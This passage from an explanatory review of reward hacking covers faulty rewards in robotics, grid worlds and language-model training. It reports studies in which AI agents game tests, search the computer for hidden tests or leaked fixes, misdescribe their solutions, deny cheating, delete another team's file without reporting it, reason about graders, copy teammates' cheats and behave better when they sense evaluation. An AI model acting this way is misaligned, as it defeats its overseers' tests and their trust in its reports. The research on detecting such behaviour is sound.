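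Comparisons between models from different companies are harder to interpret. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents see some tests while they worked and kept others hidden. The gap between the two pass rates was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary incompetence. A model that can make features work separately but not together will do worse on the hidden tests without exploiting anything. The models also differ in more than capability, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against inferring an effect of scale from such comparisons.

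### Finding a loophole and using it

A model that is able to exploit a reward may still not do so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies the tendency to exploit separately from the ability, using tasks designed with loopholes that take little skill to exploit. In one task, the model could meet its sales quota only by recording invalid sales.

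In each of four pairs of models, the second model came from the first through additional training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. This training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170% relative to the first model's rate. Model size can't explain the increase, but ability may explain part of it, since some of the first models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that test cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

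Beigi and colleagues measured ability more directly. They showed models examples of cheating code and asked whether the code solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did well on all three questions for 10% of the examples, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so for 78%, so ability and hacking both rose with size. However, a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained to follow instructions scored 82%, the highest of any model in this comparison, yet hacked less often than the other instruction-trained models. The researchers suggest that its safety training held it back, but they did not test this separately.

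They also took a 14-billion-parameter model that was cheating on 40% of problems and switched it to a reward based on the complete tests. Its hacking rate dropped to 3%, but its score on the questions about cheating code barely changed, because it still knew how the loopholes worked. When they brought back the faulty reward after 80 training steps, the model returned to a hacking rate of 25% in only 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

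## Does the same error occur in language models?

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The same kind of error occurs in this second stage as with the robot arm, and not only in experiments. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies report reward hacking by their leading models in the documents they release with them.

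### Where the reward comes from

For a chat assistant, the reward can come from a reward model trained on human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts this with reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the outcome. That is one reason reinforcement learning became central to models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

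In programming, the automatic check is usually a set of software tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how developers build such tasks. They find a bug that the programmers of a public software project once fixed, and reset the project to the version just before the fix. The model gets this old version and a description of the bug. The developers hold back tests that fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one, and the model earns its reward if those tests pass when it has finished. Nobody has to read the model's code, so developers can train on a very large number of tasks.

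When a program can't check the answers to a task, developers can have another language model grade them. In *RubricEM* (2026), for example, a judge model scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Mahmoud and colleagues graded their medical answers in much the same way.

### Passing tests and tall bricks

A program that passes its tests usually works, just as a brick 3 cm above the table was usually in the arm's grip. Both measures fail when there is another way to satisfy them. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and the tests use only three lists. If the function returns stored answers for those three lists, the model gets the full reward, even though the function can't sort any other list.

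| Source of reward | What the designer wants | What the reward measures | What else scores well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height test | the arm holds the brick | a point on the brick is high enough | a tipped brick |
| Software tests | the program works | the tests pass | a program that works only on the tested inputs |
| Reward model | a good answer | a prediction of what people prefer | an answer with features that people tend to like |
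| Grader model | an answer that meets the criteria | the grader's verdict | an answer that misleads the grader |

A grader reads what the model writes, so the model's wording can influence the verdict directly. The height test lacked this weakness because the arm could change the measured height only by moving the brick. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained against a judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or tricked the judge by impersonating it.

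Programming tasks can also have flaws unrelated to their tests. Developers usually create a task by copying a project's whole history and restoring the code to the version before a fix. If they forget to delete the later history, a model can find the fix there, copy it, and pass every test.

Copying the fix differs from tipping the brick because the copied fix is correct and the program works. Someone who only wants the bug gone might be satisfied. But the developers wanted to teach the model how to find such fixes, and the reward depends only on the finished program. The closest parallel is the simulated robot that slid along with its legs hooked together, where the loophole was in the environment.

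### Coding models that search for the answer

While sorting candidate training tasks by difficulty, Gui discovered by accident that models kept searching the project's history for a future version that might contain the solution.

Gui chose 20 hard tasks from three large projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Eight models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline. Gui deleted all later history from the copies of the projects, cut off the network and let the models read files but not change them. The models therefore could not find the answers by searching, and the study counts how often they tried.

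Gui sorted the attempts into three levels of severity. In the mildest, the model looks for later versions using ordinary features of the version-control system, the software that records a project's history. In the next, it searches that system's internal storage for versions that no longer appear in the history. In the most serious, it leaves the project and searches the rest of the computer for a newer copy or the hidden tests. Gui did not count it as cheating when a model produced a fix it had memorized from its training data.

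Nearly every model made such attempts, and they occurred on all but two of the 20 tasks. Models typically tried to solve the problem honestly and started searching when they got stuck. The baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, had one hit, on a build-failure task where looking through installed packages is normal.

For example, in a run on a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that benchmarks often copy the whole project, and that the fix might therefore still be in the copy. It then searched one possible location after another. In another run, on an FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When that and several other searches failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the code.

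Gui attributes this shortcut to earlier training on tasks that did leak the answer. A rough calculation shows why such leaks would teach the habit mainly for hard tasks. Suppose a model searches for the answer whenever it fails to solve a task honestly, and the search succeeds half the time. Searching would raise its success rate from 95% to 97.5% on an easy task, but from 20% to 60% on a hard one. Training would therefore reinforce the search much more strongly on hard tasks, and Gui did find more attempts there.

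However, the same pattern would appear if models tried something else when they got stuck, as people do. Gui could not inspect the models' training tasks, so the explanation remains an inference. The instructions, as described, include no rule against looking for an existing fix. A professional programmer who learned that the project had already fixed the bug would normally use that fix, but searching the whole computer for hidden tests is harder to excuse.

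Other investigations found similar behaviour where the answer really was available. Gui cites a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which describes models finding leaked solutions and copying the grader's answers. According to Gui, the software company Cursor reported that most of one leading model's successes on a coding benchmark came from retrieving the existing fix, and that the model's score fell substantially when it could not access the code's history or the web. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

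### Grid worlds with a hidden score

These studies are all limited because outsiders don't know what rewards the companies used in training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, avoided this problem by using small grid worlds from 2017, in which researchers know both the specified reward and the true one. They gave each model the grid as text, the symbol that represented it, and the possible moves, but didn't tell it the aim of the task. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives average scores for two of the four models.

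| Task | GPT-5-mini, specified | GPT-5-mini, true | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, specified | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

The clearest gap is in Absent Supervisor, where a short path leads through a dangerous area and the specified reward penalises taking it only when a supervisor is present. The models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gap arises because the reward leaves out part of the harm, not because the models waited for the supervisor to leave.

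In Boat Race, which resembles the CoastRunners game, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, repeatedly collecting the same reward. At one point it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it continued. Çağatan and Zhao count this as reward hacking. However, Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the course and scored higher on both rewards, so the loop was a poor strategy even for the specified reward. It looks more like the poor local optimum that Irpan described, where a learner settles for the first strategy that earns reward.

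A good score can be misleading too. In Safe Interruptibility, the true reward measures whether the agent lets itself be switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but only because it misidentified the square that switches it off as an object to collect.

The models did not know the aim, so they may have failed because they guessed it wrongly. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that the aim of Boat Race was to complete laps. The model's true reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below the 48.4 that the Thinking model achieved without being told. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main problem. Their results don't quite support this, because a single sentence closed just over half the gap between the two models, and some of the rest may be a difference in ability.

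Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the specified rewards. The specified reward went up, but the true reward did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence. A language model starts with a reasonable strategy, training reinforces it, and the model stops exploring before it finds the safe alternative. The robot arm started with no competence, but it probably got stuck on tipping in a similar way, because it discovered tipping before stacking. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor more precise credit for individual actions solved the problem.

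### Reasoning about the grader

The robot arm received only joint angles and brick positions, which didn't refer to a reward function. A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people train and test language models, so it can reason about what a grader will probably reward. Researchers at OpenAI call reasoning about tests and rewards "metagaming". They report that by the end of one stage of training, this reasoning was so elaborate that it was sometimes hard to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

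This raises the possibility that a model behaves well only because it expects good behaviour to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They train copies of a model on invented documents that describe a grader's preferences. For instance, one copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task, while another's describe a grader that rewards honesty. If the model isn't seeking the grader's reward, both copies should behave much the same.

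To check the method, the researchers trained a model to reward hack. Its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33% before this training to 86% after it. They also compared two versions of a model related to OpenAI's o3, from earlier and later in its reinforcement learning, and found that the later version followed the documents far more closely. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking.

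A simpler version of the test, which describes the grader's preferences in the prompt, did not show this increase. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on these experiments, reports roughly the same signals of reward-seeking in both versions of the model, with the earlier version scoring higher on one group of tests. The researchers think that the later model had become suspicious of such prompts. In one example, it described the statement about graders as a possible "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". This explanation is plausible, but if they read a flat result as a sign of suspicion, the prompt-based test can't count against their conclusion. The case for an increase therefore rests mainly on the experiments with invented documents.

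Explicit metagaming seems to be rare in everyday use. In samples of real use cited in the discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures include only metagaming that a model wrote in its reasoning and that the reviewers' filter caught. A commenter in the same discussion quotes an earlier analysis that found metagaming increasing during part of o3's training, before any safety training.

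### When the habit spreads

The robot arm learned nothing about other tasks from tipping a brick over. But a language model uses the same network for every task, so a faulty reward on one task may change its behaviour on others.

In a 2025 paper, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined "emergent misalignment", broader bad behaviour that grows out of reward hacking. Hu and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that hacking in training could lead a model to sabotage research, and an August 2026 Anthropic study as evidence that it could lead to cyberattacks. They write only that research "suggests" such a spread. If they are right, a faulty test suite can cause harm beyond bad code, and developers can't estimate the harm by looking only at the tasks with the fault.

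Cheating can also spread among agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

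Marking the cheat as rejected helped somewhat, but most agents still copied it. When an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% still cheated. The effect also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

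Reinforcement learning would make rejected attempts less frequent, because such attempts would earn a low reward, but these agents were not learning from rewards during the experiment. They read about a method and used it, often after reading that it had failed. Vaid's instructions gave a poor criterion, passing the visible tests, which probably helps explain the 33%. The instructions can't explain the difference between agents that saw a cheat and agents that didn't, because both groups had the same ones.

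### How often do current models cheat?

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table combines figures from both sources.

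| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with open weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These estimates are imprecise. According to Faisal, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

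Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. This was clearly bad behaviour, but it doesn't depend on a flaw in any reward function that the agent could see. The tracker measures how models behave, so a high rate of cheating doesn't show whether a bad reward in training was the cause.

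Rates also vary a lot between sets of tasks. Gray Swan measured 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark of tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating.

In one of the tasks from the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model cheats less when there are signs that its behaviour is being measured, a benchmark with such signs will understate how often it cheats in actual use.

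peralice calls the result very tentative, as it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. The added line may also have done more than reveal a test. A person who hears "we are measuring how you behave" will reasonably conclude that manners matter more than the score, and the model may have taken the line as a hint about the task.

Even a careful reader can undercount cheating. When peralice looked at the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, they at first seemed to be false alarms, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On closer inspection, the code used different numbers from those in the descriptions, which changed what the solution did.

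Anthropic's audits also suggest that awareness of testing influences its newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked a belief that it was being tested to something it chose to do, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a measured cheating rate for this awareness.

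### A habit with no faulty reward behind it

The comparison with the bricks works better for a model in training than for a finished one, because nothing is being reinforced while a finished model does a user's work.

In Gui's study, the searches for a leaked fix could not succeed and no training took place, so they earned the models no reward. If Gui is right about where the searches came from, they are a habit left over from earlier training, where the error was in the rewards or environments. This resembles the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although that agent's reward had been correct all along.

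The robot arm also had no source of information about stacking apart from its reward, whereas language models can often describe the intended task well. Beigi and colleagues found that models could explain why a piece of cheating code was wrong and why the tests would still accept it. Since such a model can already identify what its user wants, improving the tests only changes which behaviour is rewarded.

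The reward was the arm's only specification of the task. A language model has at least two specifications, the rewards from its training and the instructions it is given, and they can conflict. For example, a user may ask for a working program when the model's training rewarded any code that passed the tests.

### Unclear instructions

If instructions are part of the specification, they can be faulty too. Hoang (2026) argues in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* that some supposed cheating comes from ambiguous instructions.

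One example is a chess test in which the prompt tells GPT-6 Astra that the test measures "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs, and only a win scores. Stockfish, a strong chess engine, is available on the same computer. In Hoang's replication of an earlier experiment, Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang asks what counts as the ability of a model that OpenAI trained to use tools. A model could sensibly count the tools it finds as part of its ability.

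Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition requiring the judgements to come from the model's own thinking. It did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read the definition in all five games, never used the engine and lost every time. Hoang then tried 41 variations of the prompt and ran the five most promising ten more times each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" alone reduced engine use to one game in ten. With a definition that read only "Your own knowledge", it was three in ten.

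Astra accepted certain defeat once the rule was clear, which is good evidence that it was not determined to win by any means. It is weaker evidence that Astra had misunderstood the original prompt, because a model that knew what the testers meant, but used the engine as long as nothing ruled it out, would have produced the same results. Astra did not mention the engine, which slightly favors the explanation that it knew what the testers meant, though nobody had asked it to list its tools.

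Brendan Long objects in a comment that the successful wording was found by trying many prompts, whereas someone who relies on a model for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. This is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't settle whether the behaviour counts as cheating. A system that misreads reasonable requests and one that ignores them are both unreliable, but they need different remedies.

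In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how much clearer instructions help by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and checking all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly.

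Another prompt told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under the strictest. Much of the original cheating may therefore have occurred because the models had been given no rule against it, or no reason to follow one. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more often when Kouremetis told them not to. Some also switched from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test. Ambiguity can't excuse those runs, because the prompt explicitly prohibited the behaviour.

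## Why do designers fail to foresee the error?

Experienced researchers wrote most of the faulty rewards described so far, and many of their mistakes look obvious once explained. The best evidence on why designers miss them comes from Booth and colleagues, who surveyed practitioners and watched 30 experts write a reward function. Most of the experts scored each situation by how good it was, but the learner maximises the sum of those scores over a whole episode.

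### Trial and error

The survey covered 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at the result, changed the reward and trained again. Knox reports that all eight autonomous driving research teams who described their process by email had worked the same way.

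Trial and error reveals only the errors that the learner exploits in the environments the designer tries. Seven of the 24 practitioners had seen an agent exploit a loophole and then closed it. Some of the others' reward functions may have had loopholes that their agents never found. More of them, 13, had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving. Such a change may speed up learning but make the optimal policy worse.

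The method can also fit a reward too closely to the setup in which the designer tests it. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards in different setups and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Agreement was 0.07 between rankings made with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between rankings made with two different learning rates. The researchers also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by the experts in their study. With one of these rewards, the agent averaged about 28 of an episode's 200 steps without hunger under one algorithm and about 3 under another, over 30 training runs each.

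### Thirty experts in a small grid world

The 30 experts came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had about an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the Hungry Thirsty task. In this task, the agent has to drink before it can eat, and the goal is for it to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

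Booth and colleagues then computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward, using the expert's own discount factor, and checked whether the policy kept the agent fed as much as possible. With food and water in adjacent corners of the grid, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 did. Each reward was supposed to work for every placement, so the other 16 experts (53%) had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

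Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of experts overfitted their reward. That is 15 of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy placement. This figure is less reliable. A reward counted as overfit if another reward that the same expert had tried beat it by 20,000 fed steps with any one of three standard algorithms, which is only 4 steps per episode over 5,000 training episodes. If an expert had tried four rewards, the final one was compared with three others under each algorithm, and losing any of those nine comparisons by that margin made it overfit. The test also replaced the experts' own algorithms and settings with standard ones, so it doesn't show that the final reward was better in the setup where the expert chose it. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 46%.

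One expert tried a reward that, with a standard algorithm, kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, but then submitted another that kept it fed for 0.2.

Almost all the experts (97%) added shaping rewards, although every available algorithm could learn the task from a sparse reward. The payment scheme may have encouraged this, because experts could win a $10 bonus for total performance over the whole of training, which favours rewards that algorithms learn from quickly. But for two of the four algorithms, the sparse reward did best of all 107 rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants who tuned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft also chose frequent rewards over sparse ones.

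The 53% figure comes from one task, a short session and a group made up mostly of students, so it is not an error rate for the whole field. Professional designers usually have more time. But this task has an objective that fits in one sentence and a world with very few rules, and many real tasks have neither.

### Judging each step instead of the sum

Of the 30 experts, 83% described ranking the four situations by how good they were. One of them, whom the paper calls P25, gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both. P25 thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The ranking is reasonable, since a thirsty agent can't eat, but according to Booth and colleagues, the optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

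An agent that does the task properly walks to the food and eats until it becomes thirsty, which happens with probability 0.1 at each step. It then walks back to the water, drinks and sets out again. If it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, it turns back. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food is between 3 and 9 steps from the water. These rules give the following shares of the agent's time, ignoring how an episode starts and ends.

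| Situation | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, not thirsty | 48% | 20% |
| Fed, thirsty | 5% | 2% |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 25% | 38% |
| Hungry and thirsty | 22% | 39% |

Even a perfect agent is hungry much of the time, because it has to walk. An agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step is always hungry, but we can assume it is never thirsty. The next table compares the average reward per step for these two policies. The four numbers in each reward function are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither, in that order.

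| Reward function | Stay at the water | Do the task, food 3 steps away | Do the task, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Invented: −1, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| P25: −1, 0.3, −0.35, 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23: −0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Invented: −1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.17 |

The mistake is clearest in the reward of 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty. The agent can get that reward at every step by staying where it is. Eating would add only 0.1, and it requires long walks that often leave the agent both hungry and thirsty, with a reward of −1 per step.

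With P25's reward, the two policies almost tie when the food is close, but staying at the water is clearly better when the food is far away. Another expert, P23, submitted a reward that works with nearby food and fails with distant food, which agrees with what Booth and colleagues found.

The reward in the last row gives nothing for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent earns no points at the water. When food is distant, the agent still does best by staying there, because every trip risks the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty. The sparse reward ranks the four situations more crudely, since it treats a hungry agent the same whether or not it is thirsty, but it leads to the right behaviour at either distance.

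Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward P23 submitted gives 0.5 for that state. The paper doesn't say when P23 made the remark, so P23 may have noticed the problem only after submitting the reward.

Booth and colleagues note that Knox and Stone (2015) found a similar short-sightedness in non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback. Knox wonders whether the word "reward" is part of the cause. In everyday use, a reward is a response to something good. Some other fields, such as evolutionary computation, have a name for the total score but not for the score at each step. Nobody seems to have tested whether a different word would help.

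The brick-stacking reward has the same structure. It correctly gives less for grasping than for stacking, but Popov and colleagues saw an arm that held the brick without ever stacking it and kept collecting the 0.25 reward for grasping.

### Assumptions that nobody writes down

The tipped brick had a different cause. In their description of the reward, Popov and colleagues write that a brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is gripping it. The reward function does not include this claim, which also assumes that the point the program measures rises only when the whole brick does. Popov and colleagues had already seen this assumption fail when they wrote the description, but they still did not state it. They could easily have missed it before the arm tipped a brick over.

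A designer usually pictures an agent that is trying to do the task, perhaps clumsily. An arm that is trying to lift a brick wouldn't turn it over and leave it on the table, so the designer has no reason to ask how the reward would score that. Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly point out that people are unlikely to include a penalty for a situation they consider impossible, such as a robot jumping onto the table.

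Other assumptions concern where people will use the reward. Knox gives the example of an agent that must reach a goal in a grid as quickly as possible. The designer gives 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. This works as long as the designer knows which steps lead to the goal, but fails if someone moves the goal and leaves the reward unchanged. A reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives still works when the goal moves.

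In the Hungry Thirsty study, the food and water had 12 possible placements, and the program picked one at random for each new agent. The experts had to train at least three agents, so an expert who trained only three saw at most three placements. P23 could have watched an agent eat without difficulty in an easy placement and seen no sign that the reward would fail in a harder one.

Even a more careful designer could not imagine every behaviour that might score well, because there are far too many. The small version of the grid has 16 cells, and the agent can be hungry or not and thirsty or not, which makes 64 states. With six actions in each state, there are 6⁶⁴, or about 10⁵⁰, policies that always take the same action in the same state. Most of them produce pointless wandering, and a designer can reasonably ignore them. But training searches for the few with a high return, and some of those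 may be among the policies the designer dismissed.

### When the designer's picture of the world is wrong

The experts in the Hungry Thirsty study knew all the rules of their grid world. Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework, Expectation Alignment, also covers designers who don't. In this framework, the designer has expectations about how often the agent should visit certain states, such as never entering the lava or reaching the exit at some point. The designer accepts a reward if every policy they think it could lead to would meet these expectations in the world as they understand it. The reward is misspecified if a policy that is optimal in the real world violates any of them.

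A designer can therefore be wrong about the world, about which policy a reward will produce, or about whether a given policy meets the expectations. P25 knew how the world worked but was wrong about the policy. The supervisor who confuses the safe switch with the unsafe one is wrong about the world. The brick case is harder to classify. If Popov and colleagues chose the measuring point deliberately, they were wrong about its effect. If someone typed the wrong variable, the framework doesn't cover the case, because Mechergui and Sreedharan exclude bugs in the reward's code.

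Mechergui and Sreedharan use the two switches to prove that a designer with mistaken beliefs would sometimes accept only misspecified rewards. A reward for pressing the other switch would be correct, because it would lead the agent to safety, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake.

For some tasks, no correct reward exists even if the designer understands the world perfectly. Suppose a robot guards two rooms. At each step it either stays or switches rooms, and the designer wants it to spend a quarter of its time in the first room. A standard result for Markov decision processes is that every reward has at least one optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Here such a policy either settles in one room or alternates between them, so in the long run the robot spends all, none or half of its time in the first room. Every reward therefore has an optimal policy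 that fails to do what the designer wants. The designer can solve this by adding a clock to the state and rewarding the robot for being in the first room at every fourth step and in the second room at all other steps.

Some tasks have no correct reward, depending on what the reward function can refer to. But this doesn't excuse the best-known failures. The sparse reward was correct for the Hungry Thirsty task, and measuring the brick's lowest point would have stopped the arm from earning a grasping reward while the brick was still on the table.

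How often real designers have the wrong picture of the task is unclear. Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their method in grid worlds with simulated users, and gave those users wrong pictures by altering the task. The main version of the method also assumes that the user correctly predicts which policies are optimal, which many of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study failed to do.

### Rewards written by language models

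Researchers now often give the trial and error of designing a reward function to a language model. The model takes a description of the task and writes the function as code. A program trains an agent with that function, and the model revises the code based on the results.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for a set of grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward for this puzzle gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so 50 steps were worth as much as a 1-point reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Moving forward usually helps in a maze, so this looks like the same mistake the human experts made. Other rewards failed because the model had misunderstood the environment and, for example, used the wrong number for an action.

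The table shows average success rates on three of the puzzles. The model had a single attempt at each reward.

| Puzzle | No extra reward | Written by the model | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 2% | 58% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 12% | 31% | 29% |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 64% | 38% | 63% |

The averages don't show how much success differed between rewards. In a separate experiment on the first puzzle, Wang, Tang and colleagues trained agents from five random starting points on each of five rewards written by the model. Differences between the rewards accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, though with so few rewards the true share could be as low as 66%.

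Newer methods write rewards that score much better, but a high score can hide bad behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several of these methods on simulated robots. Each task comes with a reference reward written by people, which the language model doesn't see. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each robot completed its task and whether it did so in the way a person would expect. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl. In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

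Only two people did the ratings, and both were involved in the research, but a robot that flails is easy to tell from one that walks. It is harder to say who made the mistake. The researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop backwards and one that made it rock in place, and these earned about as much of the reference reward as the trained policies. The people who wrote the reference rewards had therefore left loopholes too. The task descriptions also contributed, because they specified what the robot should achieve but little about how. People don't write down that a robot scratching someone's arm shouldn't crush it, because a person would already know that.

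The researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as the methods improve, unless the objective includes natural behaviour. They have not tested this prediction.

### Predictable, or obvious only afterwards?

The kinds of error are fairly predictable because they recur. A bicycle in 1998, a boat in 2016 and a grid-world agent in 2026 all circled to collect reward. Simulated creatures that flipped over instead of jumping in 2008 exploited much the same error as a robot arm that tipped a brick in 2017.

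Some experimental evidence also suggests that knowing the common errors helps. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested prompts that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to improve a reward function. One group of prompts gave only the success rate and average reward from a short training run. Another group added a standard list of failures to avoid, including bonuses that pile up at every step. On the corridor puzzle, the list raised the final success rate from 12% to 71%. On the puzzle with the door, the rate went from 69% to 88%, but that difference could be due to chance. The list did not mention what had gone wrong in that run, so most of the benefit on the corridor puzzle came from general knowledge that a designer could have had beforehand.

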